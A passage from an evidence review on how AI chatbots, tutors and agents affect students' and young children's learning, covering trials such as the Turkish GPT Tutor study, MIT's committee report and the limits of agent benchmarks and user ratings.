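The tutor differed from the chatbot mainly in having the right answer and withholding it from students. Bastani and colleagues changed both at once, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. This matters for schools because newer AI models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. The problem may already be shrinking if GPT Base did harm mainly by being wrong, but greater accuracy wouldn't help if students learned less because they copied its answers.

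Bastani and colleagues argue that copying was the main cause. The most common message students sent to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and when the researchers sent it the same message, it was right only 51% of the time. Its reasoning errors lowered practice scores, as they would if students copied them. But students didn't do significantly worse on exam problems that matched the practice problems where GPT Base was more likely to make these errors, so its faulty explanations don't seem to have misled them for long.

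GPT Base's errors may still have contributed to the lower exam scores. The paper's estimates imply that scores fell by about 3.5 points on exam problems when GPT Base always got the matching practice problem right, compared with about 5.5 points overall. Neither the 3.5-point estimate nor the difference between the two figures is precise enough to rely on. Copying is the more plausible main cause, but these students had an unusually direct reason to copy because their practice scores counted towards their final grades.

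### Why "no harm" isn't "more learning"

GPT Tutor's safeguards reduced the harm that an open chatbot did, but students who had them did no better on the exam than students with a textbook. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), which describes an AI tutor for a university, cautions against treating this result as evidence that a well-designed tutor improves learning.

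Students in the GPT Tutor group more than doubled their practice scores, but scored about the same as the control group on the exam. Their exam scores were 0.4 points lower, with a confidence interval of roughly 3 points lower to 2 points higher. This result is consistent with a small benefit or a small loss, but not with a benefit close to the size of the practice gain.

The tutor told students whether an answer was right, so they could keep trying until it was. Its hints could include the next step of the solution, so a persistent student could probably get most of the steps one at a time. The control group did ordinary practice, which also builds skill. The tutor may have removed some useful effort and some useless frustration, with little effect overall.

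The tutor's benefit depends on what students would do otherwise. It did not raise exam scores in this trial, but a school might use it to prevent the five-point loss among students who already ask an open chatbot for answers.

### Six weeks after studying with ChatGPT

Barcaui gave 120 business undergraduates in Brazil two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in AI, randomly assigning them to work either with ChatGPT or without any AI. About 45 days later, they took a surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions. The ChatGPT group answered 57.5% correctly and the other group 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.12).

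The ChatGPT group had also studied for less time, 3.2 hours on average compared with 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap shrank from 11 points to 6.5 but remained significant. He concludes that AI did harm beyond reducing study time. However, a student who used ChatGPT and spent the 2.6 hours it saved on more study might have closed much of the gap. The experiment shows what happens when students stop early, as many probably would.

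It is less clear that the ChatGPT group forgot more. Barcaui didn't test anyone at the end of the two weeks, and his forgetting curves assume that every student started at 100%. The ChatGPT group may have learned less and then forgotten at the same rate.

Each student prepared one topic, but the test covered all the topics evenly, so most questions were probably about topics the student had not prepared. Those who read textbooks and articles for nearly six hours may have come across more of the neighbouring topics, so the gap could partly reflect how widely students read rather than how well they remembered what they had studied. Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, though similar numbers dropped out of each group, and nobody checked that the group without AI had really avoided it.

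Records of students' ordinary study suggest a similar pattern. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their AI use, cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutoring system over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could easily do for them, and they did worse on later supervised questions, an effect that lasted. FutureEd, a US think tank, describes *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper on mathematics students that probably reports the same research. FutureEd cautions that a single study can't settle how much students use AI or how much harm it does.

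Such records cover real coursework over years, which experiments rarely do. But nobody assigned these students to use AI, and changes in who used the system or how seriously they took it could also have affected the results. Students were supervised when they answered the later questions, so they are unlikely to have used AI on those too.

### Essays and brain recordings

In a much-publicised study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) tried to observe the missing effort directly. They divided 54 people into three groups of 18, who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Each person wrote under the same condition in the first three of four sessions, which took place over four months. Only 18 people returned for the fourth, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided used it.

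Kosmyna and colleagues used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, to study people as they wrote. They measured connectivity, meaning how strongly the signals at different electrodes were statistically linked. They report that connectivity was strongest and most widespread in people who wrote unaided and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. In the fourth session, former ChatGPT users showed reduced connectivity in two frequency bands. The researchers suggest that using AI builds up a "cognitive debt", in which people save effort now but their thinking suffers later.

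Measuring connectivity can show that brain activity differs between tasks, but it can't show that somebody learned less or became worse at writing. Writing a paragraph and editing a chatbot's paragraph are different tasks, so we would expect the recordings to differ. Kosmyna herself says in Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* that more connectivity may mean a person is more engaged, but it may also mean that they are thinking inefficiently or feel overwhelmed.

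The paper's method of counting connections is another difficulty. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) explain in their comment on the study that a connection counted as significant when it was stronger in one group than in another. A group with fewer such connections therefore doesn't necessarily have less brain activity overall. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group had more of them than the people who wrote unaided.

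Stanković and colleagues calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The final session had only 18, divided between two different switches, which is far too few even by the usual, less demanding standards. The study's researchers also ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without clearly explaining how they chose the tests or corrected for the number of them. With so many tests, some differences would look significant by chance.

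The former ChatGPT users may also have needed time to adjust in the fourth session, because it was their first time writing unaided in the study. The people who began without tools had already done so three times. Stanković and colleagues also point out that participants wrote on familiar topics in that session, which could have changed how they worked. A group that kept using the same tool on a familiar topic would have helped to separate these effects.

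ChatGPT users also struggled to quote accurately from their own essays. This is a real difference in behaviour, but people find it harder to quote sentences they didn't compose, and remembering a sentence is different from understanding an argument. The search-engine group quoted about as well as the group with no tools, so outside help didn't always weaken memory. The last session's quoting results are of little use, because the paper reports in one place that the former ChatGPT users quoted more accurately than the other group and in another that they did worse.

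The study therefore adds very little evidence that AI reduces learning. Barcaui's experiment is also flawed, but it did test what students knew.

### Trials in which AI tutors helped

The most encouraging university result comes from a physics course. Kestin and colleagues (2025) designed an AI tutor around research on teaching and compared it with active-learning classes, in which students solve and discuss problems instead of only listening. Each student tried both, in random order. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* reports that students learned more with the tutor, as measured immediately afterwards.

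Active learning is already a demanding way to teach, so the AI tutor faced a harder comparison than it would have against a conventional lecture. The physics result doesn't contradict the Turkish trial, where the AI supplemented individual practice after a teacher had reviewed the topic. In the physics course, it replaced a class session. A tutor that lets students work at their own pace may help more when the alternative is a group that has to move together. But the physics students weren't tested again later, so the advantage could be temporary.

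*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) compared mathematics help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, and no help among 274 people. The ChatGPT group improved by 17% and the group without help by 1.85%. The difference in improvement between the ChatGPT and human tutor groups was not statistically significant.

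The help drew on worked solutions, so seeing a finished answer doesn't always prevent learning. Someone who studies a solution can use it as a model when they then have to solve a similar problem, much as people in Lira and colleagues' experiment improved after seeing a good cover letter. The help was also compared with a weaker alternative than in the Turkish trial, where the control group had a textbook, notes and a teacher's review.

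*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK schools in which LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, drafted messages to students using an online mathematics platform. Human tutors checked each draft and approved the vast majority without changes. This is good evidence that experienced tutors usually found the drafts acceptable, but weaker evidence about lasting learning, which the paper acknowledges would need a different study. The comparison with human tutoring may also understate what LearnLM added, because tutors could pick up ideas from its drafts and use them in sessions without it.

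AI can also help tutors guide students rather than give them answers. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites a system called Tutor CoPilot, whose suggestions led human tutors to ask more guiding questions and reveal fewer answers. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* reports that an AI mentor supported disadvantaged students' ability to plan and manage their own study. The mentor had to focus on strategy and reflection and was not allowed to supply answers.

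These trials show that students can learn, at least for a short time, with AI help designed for learning, but not what happens when they use a general chatbot at home. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of the evidence, concludes that general tools such as ChatGPT can harm critical thinking when students use them without support designed for learning, and that overdependence can impair memory. Microsoft sells AI to schools, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate these problems.

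How students use an AI tool affects their learning, as does the tool's design. Students can use AI in place of their own practice (*substitute use*) or alongside it (*complement use*). *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* cites work by Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting which found that this difference affects whether students learn. It also cites surveys of college students in science and technical subjects, in which 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers. Reyes found that students gained more from using AI to explain concepts than to write text, which fits the distinction between complement and substitute use.

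A meta-analysis, which combines results from many studies, can measure AI's effect on learning only if it separates scores students earned with AI from those they earned alone. In the Turkish trial, GPT Base raised scores on practice problems, which students solved with AI, by about 0.48 standard deviations. It lowered scores on the exam, which they took without AI, by about 0.19. Averaging the two would give a benefit of about 0.14, although the students had learned less than the control group.

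### Whether students can tell how much they learned

Students in the Turkish trial overestimated how much AI had helped them. Those who had used GPT Base did worse on the exam, but didn't think they had done worse or learned less. Those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better, but they had not.

Bastani and colleagues had asked the students a difficult question, because a student knew how practice had gone with the chatbot but not how she would have done with only a textbook. She would have had to guess, and it would have been tempting to rely on her page of correct answers. Learners in the older experiments on practice and memory made a similar mistake.

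A student who mistakes the chatbot's work for her own progress may stop studying too soon or choose the chatbot again. Such misjudgements also make surveys harder to interpret. The 54% who said they used AI to support their reasoning may have described their intentions accurately without knowing whether the AI helped them reason.

A student could check more reliably whether she can do a problem herself by solving a similar one the next day without the chatbot. This wouldn't show how much she would have learned without AI.

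### When AI can do the whole assignment

In almost all of these experiments, students still had to ask for help one question at a time. An agent could take an assignment from a course website, find the readings, write the essay or program, check it against the marking criteria and hand it in. The student would not need to read any of the work, whereas a student who copies from a chatbot at least sees the answer.

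MIT's committee report on AI in teaching, learning and research training (2026) finds that AI can already produce credible responses to almost any written assignment in the university's undergraduate courses, including proofs and programs. This is strong evidence that students could avoid the practice their courses depend on. The report doesn't show how many do so, or how much less they learn. The experiments with chatbots suggest that the loss could be large, because a student who hands over a whole assignment is using AI entirely as a substitute for their own work, but the experiments don't measure that loss.

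Students told the committee that they were most tempted to hand work to AI when they feared missing a deadline, which is also when an agent would save them the most time. Since students often have several deadlines in the same week, a few decisions to use an agent could remove most of their practice in a subject, even if each decision seemed sensible.

However, a completed assignment matters less if the student then does something harder with it. MIT's advanced software engineering course once had to limit projects to what students could build in a term. With AI coding tools, students can now produce nearly professional software and spend more time comparing designs in realistic use. The committee asks whether most students still need to be able to write complex programs by hand, but leaves the answer to individual departments, which will have to decide which skills later work depends on.

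Agents could also replace the practice students get as research assistants. Some instructors told the committee that they were considering using AI agents instead of undergraduates for this work. At MIT, 93% of undergraduates take part in a research programme. They may work more slowly than an agent, but the programme exists to teach them. Like junior lawyers, students could lose the chance to learn because someone else chose to use AI.

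### How MIT responded

In January 2026, MIT set up a committee of students, faculty and staff. The committee found signs that AI was undermining students' mastery and confidence, and that fewer students were attending office hours or joining online discussions. It also heard that students were meeting less often in study groups. When MIT released the report in August, its president called the arrival of generative AI a "watershed" for higher education (Kornbluth, 2026, *AI and education*).

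These findings come partly from listening sessions and anecdotes, and the committee didn't compare what students knew before and after AI arrived. So they are better evidence of what worries people at one unusually technical university than of how much learning has suffered. Still, the fall in attendance suggests a loss that wouldn't show up in exam scores. A student who asks a chatbot instead of a study group may get a better explanation but lose practice explaining the problem to somebody else.

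The committee recommends that instructors decide what students should be able to do before judging whether AI helps or hinders it. It says that every class should have a clear AI policy that gives reasons, and that every subject should include regular work with other people. It also says instructors should consider oral exams, portfolios and conversations about work that students did outside class. The committee warns against simply giving more weight to timed exams, since students would then have less reason to put effort into the long problem sets they learn from.

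It also advises against relying on software that claims to detect AI writing. Such software can wrongly flag non-native English speakers, even a low error rate can make students anxious, and students can use other AI tools to disguise the text. Instructors who use AI for teaching materials or feedback should disclose it, because students resented restrictions on AI from teachers who seemed to be delegating their own work to it.

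The committee proposes teaching students to check AI's output and to recognise when not to use it, rather than keeping them away from AI. In an autumn 2025 survey, more than two-thirds of the students who responded expected AI to be important in their careers, but only a quarter thought MIT was preparing them adequately to use it. The report also suggests that departments could offer some courses with heavy AI use and others with very little. If departments tested students from both kinds of course on the same material without AI, they could learn something about how AI use affects learning, though students who chose each kind might differ from the start.

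Most of this remains advice. According to MIT's *AI use policy and resources for instructors* (2026), the university did not generally require classes to have an AI policy in autumn 2026, although many already had one. Students had told the committee that the rules were confusing and varied widely between instructors. A student taking four subjects that term could still have had to follow four different sets of rules.

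## What is known about younger children

The MIT students learned to read, write and do arithmetic before a chatbot could do these things for them. A child who is eight in late 2026 was about four when ChatGPT came out. To write a story about a lost dog for her teacher, she has to invent a plot, remember it while she works out the spelling, keep going when she gets stuck, and notice when a sentence makes no sense. She can't yet do any of this well, and an AI system could write the whole story in seconds.

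Children, like the novice in the simple model of lost practice, have no earlier level of skill to return to. Brookings' *Is it time to measure cognitive stunting?* therefore rejects the term "cognitive decline" for children, who are still building their cognitive abilities.

Those abilities also build on one another. *ELLA* (Antony, Cao and colleagues, 2026) explains that a young child's vocabulary predicts how well she will later understand what she reads, and that reading then lets her learn other subjects. A small early loss or gain could therefore grow. Young children are also still learning to plan, persist and judge what they know, the abilities adults use to decide when to rely on AI.

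### How many children use AI

The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, but many younger children use them. In a nationally representative US survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17, 36% of nine-year-olds and 55% of eleven-year-olds had used a chatbot or AI companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). About a quarter of those aged 9 to 12 used AI at least weekly. Those who used it the day before the survey spent about an hour with it.

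Maheux (2026) reports much lower figures from a study of 6,488 US children and teenagers aged 4 to 17. Only 9% of those aged 8 to 9 and 20% of those aged 10 to 12 used generative AI apps on their devices. Across all ages, use averaged 2.37 minutes a day, with a small group of heavy users. These figures and the survey's can both be right, because the survey counted anyone who had ever tried AI, perhaps on a parent's phone, and it came out eight months later.

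These figures cover chatbots and similar apps, and they don't distinguish a child who asks for a finished story from one who asks how to spell "collar". The research on young children is about chatbots, voice assistants, robots and toys, so it is only indirectly relevant to agents that complete whole tasks.

### Language

Young children learn much of their language by talking with someone who responds to them. In *dialogic reading*, an adult pauses during a story to ask open questions, such as why the dog is hiding, then repeats good answers and expands incomplete ones. An AI system might help a child by doing this when no adult is free, but it might hold her back if it replaced an adult who would have done it better.

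In *Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children's story comprehension via enhancing engagement*, Xu, Aubele and Vigil (2022) randomly assigned 117 children aged 3 to 6 to share a story with either a voice agent or an adult. In each case, the partner either asked questions during the story or did not. The agent's questions helped children understand the story, much as an adult's questions did. They also led children to talk more about the story and less about other things.

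The researchers tested comprehension of that story right after the reading, so they didn't measure whether the children's language improved in general. With only about 29 children in each group, the experiment could, by a rough calculation, have missed a difference of half a standard deviation between the agent and the adult.

Children with weaker language skills may benefit less. Cheng, Yin and colleagues, in *Chatbot dialogic reading boosts comprehension for Chinese kindergarteners with higher language skills*, used the same design with 148 children, nearly six years old on average, from less resourced families in Beijing. The chatbot's support was comparable to a person's, but the gain in comprehension went to children whose language was already stronger. The result is least encouraging for children who hear too little language at home, the group people often propose chatbots to help.

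A third experiment, *Parent-led vs. AI-guided dialogic reading* (2025), tested 67 children aged 5 to 8 who were learning English as a foreign language. Those who read an e-book with an AI partner understood it better than those who read with a parent, and learned about as many words. Both results held when the children were tested again later. The comparison may have favoured the AI, because some parents were probably not confident in English. The children who read with a parent showed more feeling and talked more about the story. If a family replaced bedtime reading with the AI e-book, the child might understand more of each story but get less practice at speaking.

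There is little evidence from longer use. Antony and colleagues built a robot that tells stories containing words chosen by parents, and placed it in the homes of ten children aged 4 to 6 for eight days. Eight days is long enough to find out whether a child gets bored with the robot, but ten children are too few to measure reliably how much it teaches. Antony and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which preschoolers who used a robot for two months improved more in storytelling and word recognition than those who used a tablet program.

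AI partners can also help children learn science. Xu and colleagues describe an earlier study in which talking about science with an animated character during a video helped children learn scientific vocabulary. Xu, in *Different but complementary*, lists a 2024 paper that found AI improved what children learned from science programmes on television. Here the AI adds conversation to something children would otherwise watch in silence, so it displaces little useful practice.

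### Attention and self-control

*Executive function* is a child's ability to hold her attention on a task, resist distractions and plan. A child who can get any answer immediately may get less practice at waiting and working things out. Tech Policy Press' *Beta testing childhood* supports this concern with a study that tested 667 primary-school children across the pandemic. School closures set back their executive function by an estimated 11 to 12 months, and afterwards it developed at 65% to 74% of the earlier rate.

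The article argues that AI in classrooms would do the same kind of harm by displacing active thinking. But school closures also took away friends, teachers and a daily routine, which a class that uses AI still has, and many families were ill or short of money at the time. The pandemic study is good evidence that a large change in children's daily lives can slow the growth of self-control, but it isn't evidence about AI.

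In the trial with parents, children looked at the e-book more when they read with the AI. This measures attention during an enjoyable activity, not whether a child can concentrate on something dull, which is closer to what teachers and parents worry about.

### Persistence

The best evidence on persistence involves adults who help too much. *Children persist less when parents take over* (Berger, 2021) describes an observational study and two experiments by Julia Leonard and Allyson Mackey of the University of Pennsylvania, which found that children persisted less when adults took over from them. This resembles the experiments in which adults skipped more problems after losing access to an AI assistant, and the high-school trial in Turkey, where many students asked the chatbot for the answer.

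Even so, a chatbot may not affect a child as a parent does. If a father takes a shoelace out of his daughter's hands, she may conclude that he thinks she can't tie it. A chatbot usually helps only when asked, and she may not care about its opinion of her. But a chatbot is always available, so she could ask it for far more help than any adult would give. Experiments with parents can't show which of these differences matters more.

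*Dyadic Decisions About Effort* (2026) argues that children can't and shouldn't persist at everything, and that they learn partly from caregivers what is worth the effort. An AI does a seven-year-old no harm by letting her abandon an impossible puzzle, but it would need to distinguish the puzzles within her reach from those that aren't, as a good teacher does.

### Memory and reasoning

Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) review considerable evidence that learners are less likely to recall information they can save to a computer, at least partly because they put in less effort. This research isn't specific to children, who use outside aids differently from adults.

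The review *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* describes an experiment in which children aged about 7 to 13 had to remember either one thing or three, and could set reminders on a tablet. Those aged 11 and over set more reminders when they had more to remember, as adults do. Those under nine set reminders equally often in both cases, even though they knew they were more likely to forget when they had three things to remember.

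Younger children may use aids too little. According to *The critical-thinking paradox in generative AI-integrated learning*, pupils aged about 7 to 11 relied on their own memory in a word-pair memory test when an aid would have helped, while those aged about 12 to 15 relied on the aid too much. If the same pattern holds for AI, over-reliance would become more likely at about the age when most children have started to use it. The pattern may not hold, because asking a talking device for an answer is much easier than setting a reminder.

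Children can also learn when an aid is worth using. *Children Show More Selective Cognitive Offloading After First Being Compelled to Offload* reports that children were more selective about using an aid after they had been required to use it every time. This is a modest argument against keeping such tools from children until they are older, since they may develop some of that judgement only by using them.

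Studies of children's reasoning with AI mostly measure what the children produce while using it. *The role of generative AI in facilitating children's creative thinking* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found 22 empirical studies on creative thinking alone by May 2026. In *Floor Raiser or Ceiling Limiter?* (2026), primary-school pupils made up stories either on an ordinary storyboard or with an AI system that suggested keywords and pictures. The AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger storytellers, but only in some aspects of quality. The paper acknowledges that a longer study would be needed to find out whether the children became better storytellers. A simple removal test could have the pupils make up a story on a blank storyboard, without the AI, a month later.

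### Judging whom to trust

Young children can be selective about whom they believe. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes a standard experiment in which two people name familiar objects, and one of them keeps getting the names wrong. When the two then disagree about something new, preschoolers tend to believe the one who was right before. *Shall I Trust You?* cites a study in which four-year-olds did this but three-year-olds did not.

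This skill is hard to apply to a chatbot. The child in the experiment can catch the mistake because she already knows what a ball is called. A chatbot seldom gets such familiar things wrong. It is most likely to mislead her on subjects she knows nothing about, and there is no second speaker to disagree with it. After a hundred correct answers about animals, a sensible four-year-old would trust the next one.

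Children may also trust a machine for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *The Minds That Matter*, participants saw pictures of robots, some of which were described as having a mind, a heart or a body. They rated these robots higher, both as sources of information and as companions, than a robot without any such description. A toy that talks about its feelings might therefore seem more knowledgeable than it is.

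Observations of AI toys show how young children react when a machine makes more obvious errors. Researchers filmed 14 young children playing with Gabbo, a soft toy that holds conversations using generative AI. Several became visibly frustrated when it seemed not to listen, according to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*. When a three-year-old told the toy "I'm sad", it misheard, described itself as a happy little bot and suggested a new topic. Children also hugged and kissed the toy and said they loved it. UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) describes a session in which eight children started out curious and asked AI toys questions, though its title suggests that some came to dislike them.

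The Cambridge researchers worry that a child may confide in the toy instead of an adult and get no comfort from either. That could happen, but the researchers watched single play sessions and didn't measure effects on development. The children's frustration may also have protected them a little, because it gave them a reason to find a parent. A toy that responds better would comfort them more often and remind them less often that it is a toy.

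### Park's argument and Tsipursky's reply

In Skeptic's *When AI Thinks for Us*, professor Hyoungbin Park argues that young people build their abilities through effort. Hesitating over a hard choice trains a child to deliberate, and organising a vague idea into an essay trains her to reason. While her brain is developing, it strengthens the circuits she uses and prunes those she neglects. Generative AI gives her a polished answer without this exercise, and Park expects long-term consequences. Park wants schools to consider when and how pupils use AI, rather than ban it.

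Tsipursky replied in the same magazine in October 2026. He calls the concern reasonable but says knowledge of how young brains learn can't establish that AI causes lasting cognitive or moral harm. He asks for tests of how people perform once AI is taken away, and of whether they can spot a mistake in a convincing AI answer. Studies close to this kind have produced mixed results, and none of those he discusses measured brain development or covered years of use.

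Tsipursky is right about what would count as evidence. Park's account of the brain may be correct and still leave out how much of a child's total practice AI removes, which is what matters. A girl who lets a chatbot write one story still argues with her brother, plans a game and waits her turn that day. At an average of 2.37 minutes a day, AI use can't be displacing much practice. Park's argument is far more plausible for a child who hands most of her schoolwork to AI.

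Neither Park nor Tsipursky has much evidence about children under twelve. Park writes mainly about adolescents, and Tsipursky draws on evidence from high-school students, call-centre workers and consultants. Tsipursky's reply therefore gives parents of young children a reason to doubt confident warnings, but little reason to think heavy use is safe.

### Following children for years

No published study appears to have followed children's AI use for a year or more and measured the effect on their thinking. UNICEF's *AI for children* states that evidence is lacking on how AI affects children's cognitive, social and emotional development. In November 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still described irreversible cognitive decline from AI as a hypothesis.

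The closest data come from *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, the working paper on mathematics pupils. According to FutureEd, the changes in how pupils worked grew steadily over nearly three years and disappeared when they were supervised. But the study looked only at mathematics exercises and did not examine how young children's abilities develop.

Several longer projects have begun or are being prepared. King's College London's *Effects of technology on cognition in youth* describes a project that is inviting children from an earlier health study to take online tests of memory, attention and thinking every six months from September 2026. The project covers digital technology in general, so AI will be only part of what it measures. The John Templeton Foundation's *How to build AI platforms that promote children's character development* describes a project that will collect data over time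 on how children use chatbots and how this affects their character and beliefs. AIR plans to follow American children and their families for a hundred years in *The AI Century Study*, which has no results yet.

AIR's study will observe children without controlling who uses AI. Research on screens shows how such studies can mislead. *Screen Use and Children's Language Development From Ages 5 to 7 Years* (Yang, Furnes and colleagues, 2026) followed 747 Norwegian children through three annual tests. Most of the screen measures had no association with how quickly the children's language grew over those two years. But at the start, children who owned a digital device scored about five points lower on vocabulary than those who did not, so someone who saw only the first test could have concluded that devices hold back language.

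The owners' families may have differed from the start, or parents may have bought devices for children who already found talking hard. The study also can't rule out that the device did its harm before the first test. The time that the child's main parent spent on a smartphone did predict slower vocabulary growth. Parents absorbed in their phones may talk less to their children, but a parent under strain might also use the phone more and talk less. The researchers adjusted for education and income, which don't measure strain.

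Studies of AI will face the same problem, which could bias their results in either direction. If the first parents to buy AI tutors are wealthy ones who also read aloud every night, the tutors will look better than they are. AI will look worse than it is if overstretched schools use it to cover for missing teachers. Hours of use will also be a poor measure of exposure. *The critical-thinking paradox in generative AI-integrated learning* cites a meta-analysis showing that the effect of screens on vocabulary depends heavily on the content, how interactive it is and whether an adult helps.

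### Guidance and the evidence behind it

In its updated *Guidance on AI and Children* (2025), UNICEF Innocenti asks governments and companies to support children's development and well-being, include children in decisions about AI and prepare them for future changes. UNICEF has since warned that children are taking up AI three times faster than adults, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UNICEF cautions that children are adopting AI three times faster than adults*. Rapid uptake is a reason to find out quickly whether AI harms children, but it isn't a sign of harm.

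The Brookings report *A new direction for students in an AI world* describes a year-long global study as a "premortem", an attempt to foresee failures. It concludes that the risks to students currently overshadow the benefits. Penuel (2026), in *NEPC Review*, praises the report's breadth but finds that it doesn't weigh the evidence systematically. A premortem is a good way to list what could go wrong, but listing more risks than benefits doesn't show that the harms outweigh the benefits.

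The advice for parents is less cautious. Brookings' *Helping kids stay thinkers in the age of generative AI* (2026) says research shows that children's critical thinking weakens or fails to develop when they often let AI do their work. The experiments with young children haven't tested this claim, though it may turn out to be true. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) advises against AI toys on the principle that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy".

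| Advice | Evidence from young children | Still a precaution because |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AI toys in shared rooms and play with the child (University of Cambridge) | A toy responded badly to some children's feelings | Nobody measured later harm |
| Don't buy AI toys (Brookings) | The same kind of observation, in very small groups | Children who own the toys may or may not play and talk less |
| Don't let AI do a child's thinking (Brookings) | Children persist less when adults take over | The direct tests of AI involved adults and older students |

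Precautions with greater downsides need stronger evidence. Keeping a talking toy in the living room, where an adult can join in, is little trouble for a family. It also fits a review cited in *Designing an AI-Responsive Early Childhood Curriculum*, which found that the benefits reported by 29 studies of generative AI consistently depended on an adult taking an active part. A child whose parents can't read to her in the language she is learning could lose more if she is refused an AI reading partner, and the short trials give some reason to let her try one.

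## Why tests of AI agents miss these effects

There are many published test results for AI agents, such as reading partners and coding agents, but hardly any show how the agents affect the people who use them. Tests of coding agents, for example, usually involve no human user. In a typical test, the agent gets a copy of a software project with a known fault, reads a description of the fault, searches the files and writes a fix. A program then checks whether the repaired software behaves correctly. The testers repeat this with hundreds of faults and publish the percentage fixed.

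Tests with answers a computer can check are cheap, and anyone can repeat them. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) points out that such answers let developers improve their models quickly. But developers then concentrate on tasks with a single measure of success, and the effect on a user has no such measure.

### What the score leaves out

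An agent that fixes 80 out of 100 faults scores 80%, whether the engineers who use it are getting better or worse at tracing faults themselves. The score may not even predict how well people work with the agent. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) cites an experiment in which access to a language model didn't improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model outperformed the doctors.

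The test also ends when the task ends, perhaps after an hour, while a skill may take months to fade. Adding people to the test doesn't solve this by itself. As de Jong notes, most experiments on AI-assisted decisions measure accuracy, trust and reliance immediately after a single session. Some newer studies run for longer, but they mainly examine whether people rely on the AI appropriately. An engineer could rely appropriately on an excellent agent and still lose the ability to work without it.

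The AI is present throughout an agent test. Removing it at the end would help, but a single score without AI would be hard to interpret. A carpenter works more slowly without a power saw, but that doesn't mean the saw made her a worse carpenter. A removal test addresses this by comparing the score with a baseline or a control group. Agent tests have neither because they have no human participants.

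Finally, AI models change faster than researchers can finish long studies. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models, with GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus among the newest. About a year later, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues chose ten models that people were likely to be using, and none of the 25 was among them. A year-long study that began with GPT-5 would have covered a product that many of its users had already replaced.

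### Why satisfied users don't fill the gap

Companies train their models on people's ratings of answers. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that this practice assumes that what people like in the moment will also be good for them later. They call the narrow focus on immediate preferences *alignment myopia*.

Suppose an engineer with a deadline that afternoon can have either a finished fix in ten seconds or a hint that leaves her with twenty minutes of work. She'll sensibly prefer the fix and rate it highly. Her rating can't reflect any effect on her skill next year, because that hasn't happened yet. Sharma and colleagues' analysis of conversation ratings suggests that users may even prefer help that weakens their judgement.

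Measuring satisfaction over a longer period may not help much. Denton and colleagues describe how websites that recommend videos and posts first tried to maximise clicks. Clicks proved a poor guide to people's interests, so many sites turned to longer-term measures, such as whether people kept coming back. For an AI agent, that measure could be misleading, because an engineer who can no longer work without the agent will also keep coming back.

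Denton and colleagues review other people's research and sometimes state its findings too firmly. For example, they say the year-long hospital study of radiation planning found that expertise gradually eroded, though its evidence was mostly self-reports from staff. But their criticism of ratings doesn't depend on how common such harm is, because a rating given seconds after an answer would miss a lasting benefit just as easily.

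They also acknowledge that an AI system that withholds answers for people's own good overrides their choices, and that people disagree about what is good for them. An engineer who needs one script in an unfamiliar language may not want to learn it. With better measurements, she could see what she is giving up, though they wouldn't settle what she should want. According to Denton and colleagues, evidence about long-term effects currently usually arrives after a company has developed the model and rarely influences how it trains the next one.

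### Records of use show skills people already have

Fan explains that AI companies' records of millions of conversations don't solve the problem of short tests, because they show what people asked for and got, but not what they could do alone before or afterwards. The records mostly capture people using their existing *stock* of skill, and they don't capture the *formation* of new skill. Fan calls this the *stock–formation gap*.

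Fan combined public data on the use of Anthropic's AI with the education requirements of 670 US occupations. Occupations that usually need a university degree had an average AI exposure of 12% to 13%, compared with less than 1% for those that need little preparation. The data therefore come largely from skilled work.

This is weaker evidence about individual users. A trainee lawyer and a partner with thirty years' experience belong to the same occupation, and both might ask an AI to draft the same clause. As Fan acknowledges, the data don't show which of them is still learning.

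The records also don't reliably show how much thinking a person did. Fan separates the kind of help a system offers from the work the user does. One student can click through hints without thinking, while another carefully checks an answer the AI gave. Researchers who count hints and answers would misjudge how much thinking each student did.

Linking conversations to ordinary grades isn't enough either. Fan tried this with public data on 181 university students. They scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than on supervised exams, where they could not. But the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and importance, so the gap might have had little to do with AI. The sample was also too small to compare different ways of using AI.

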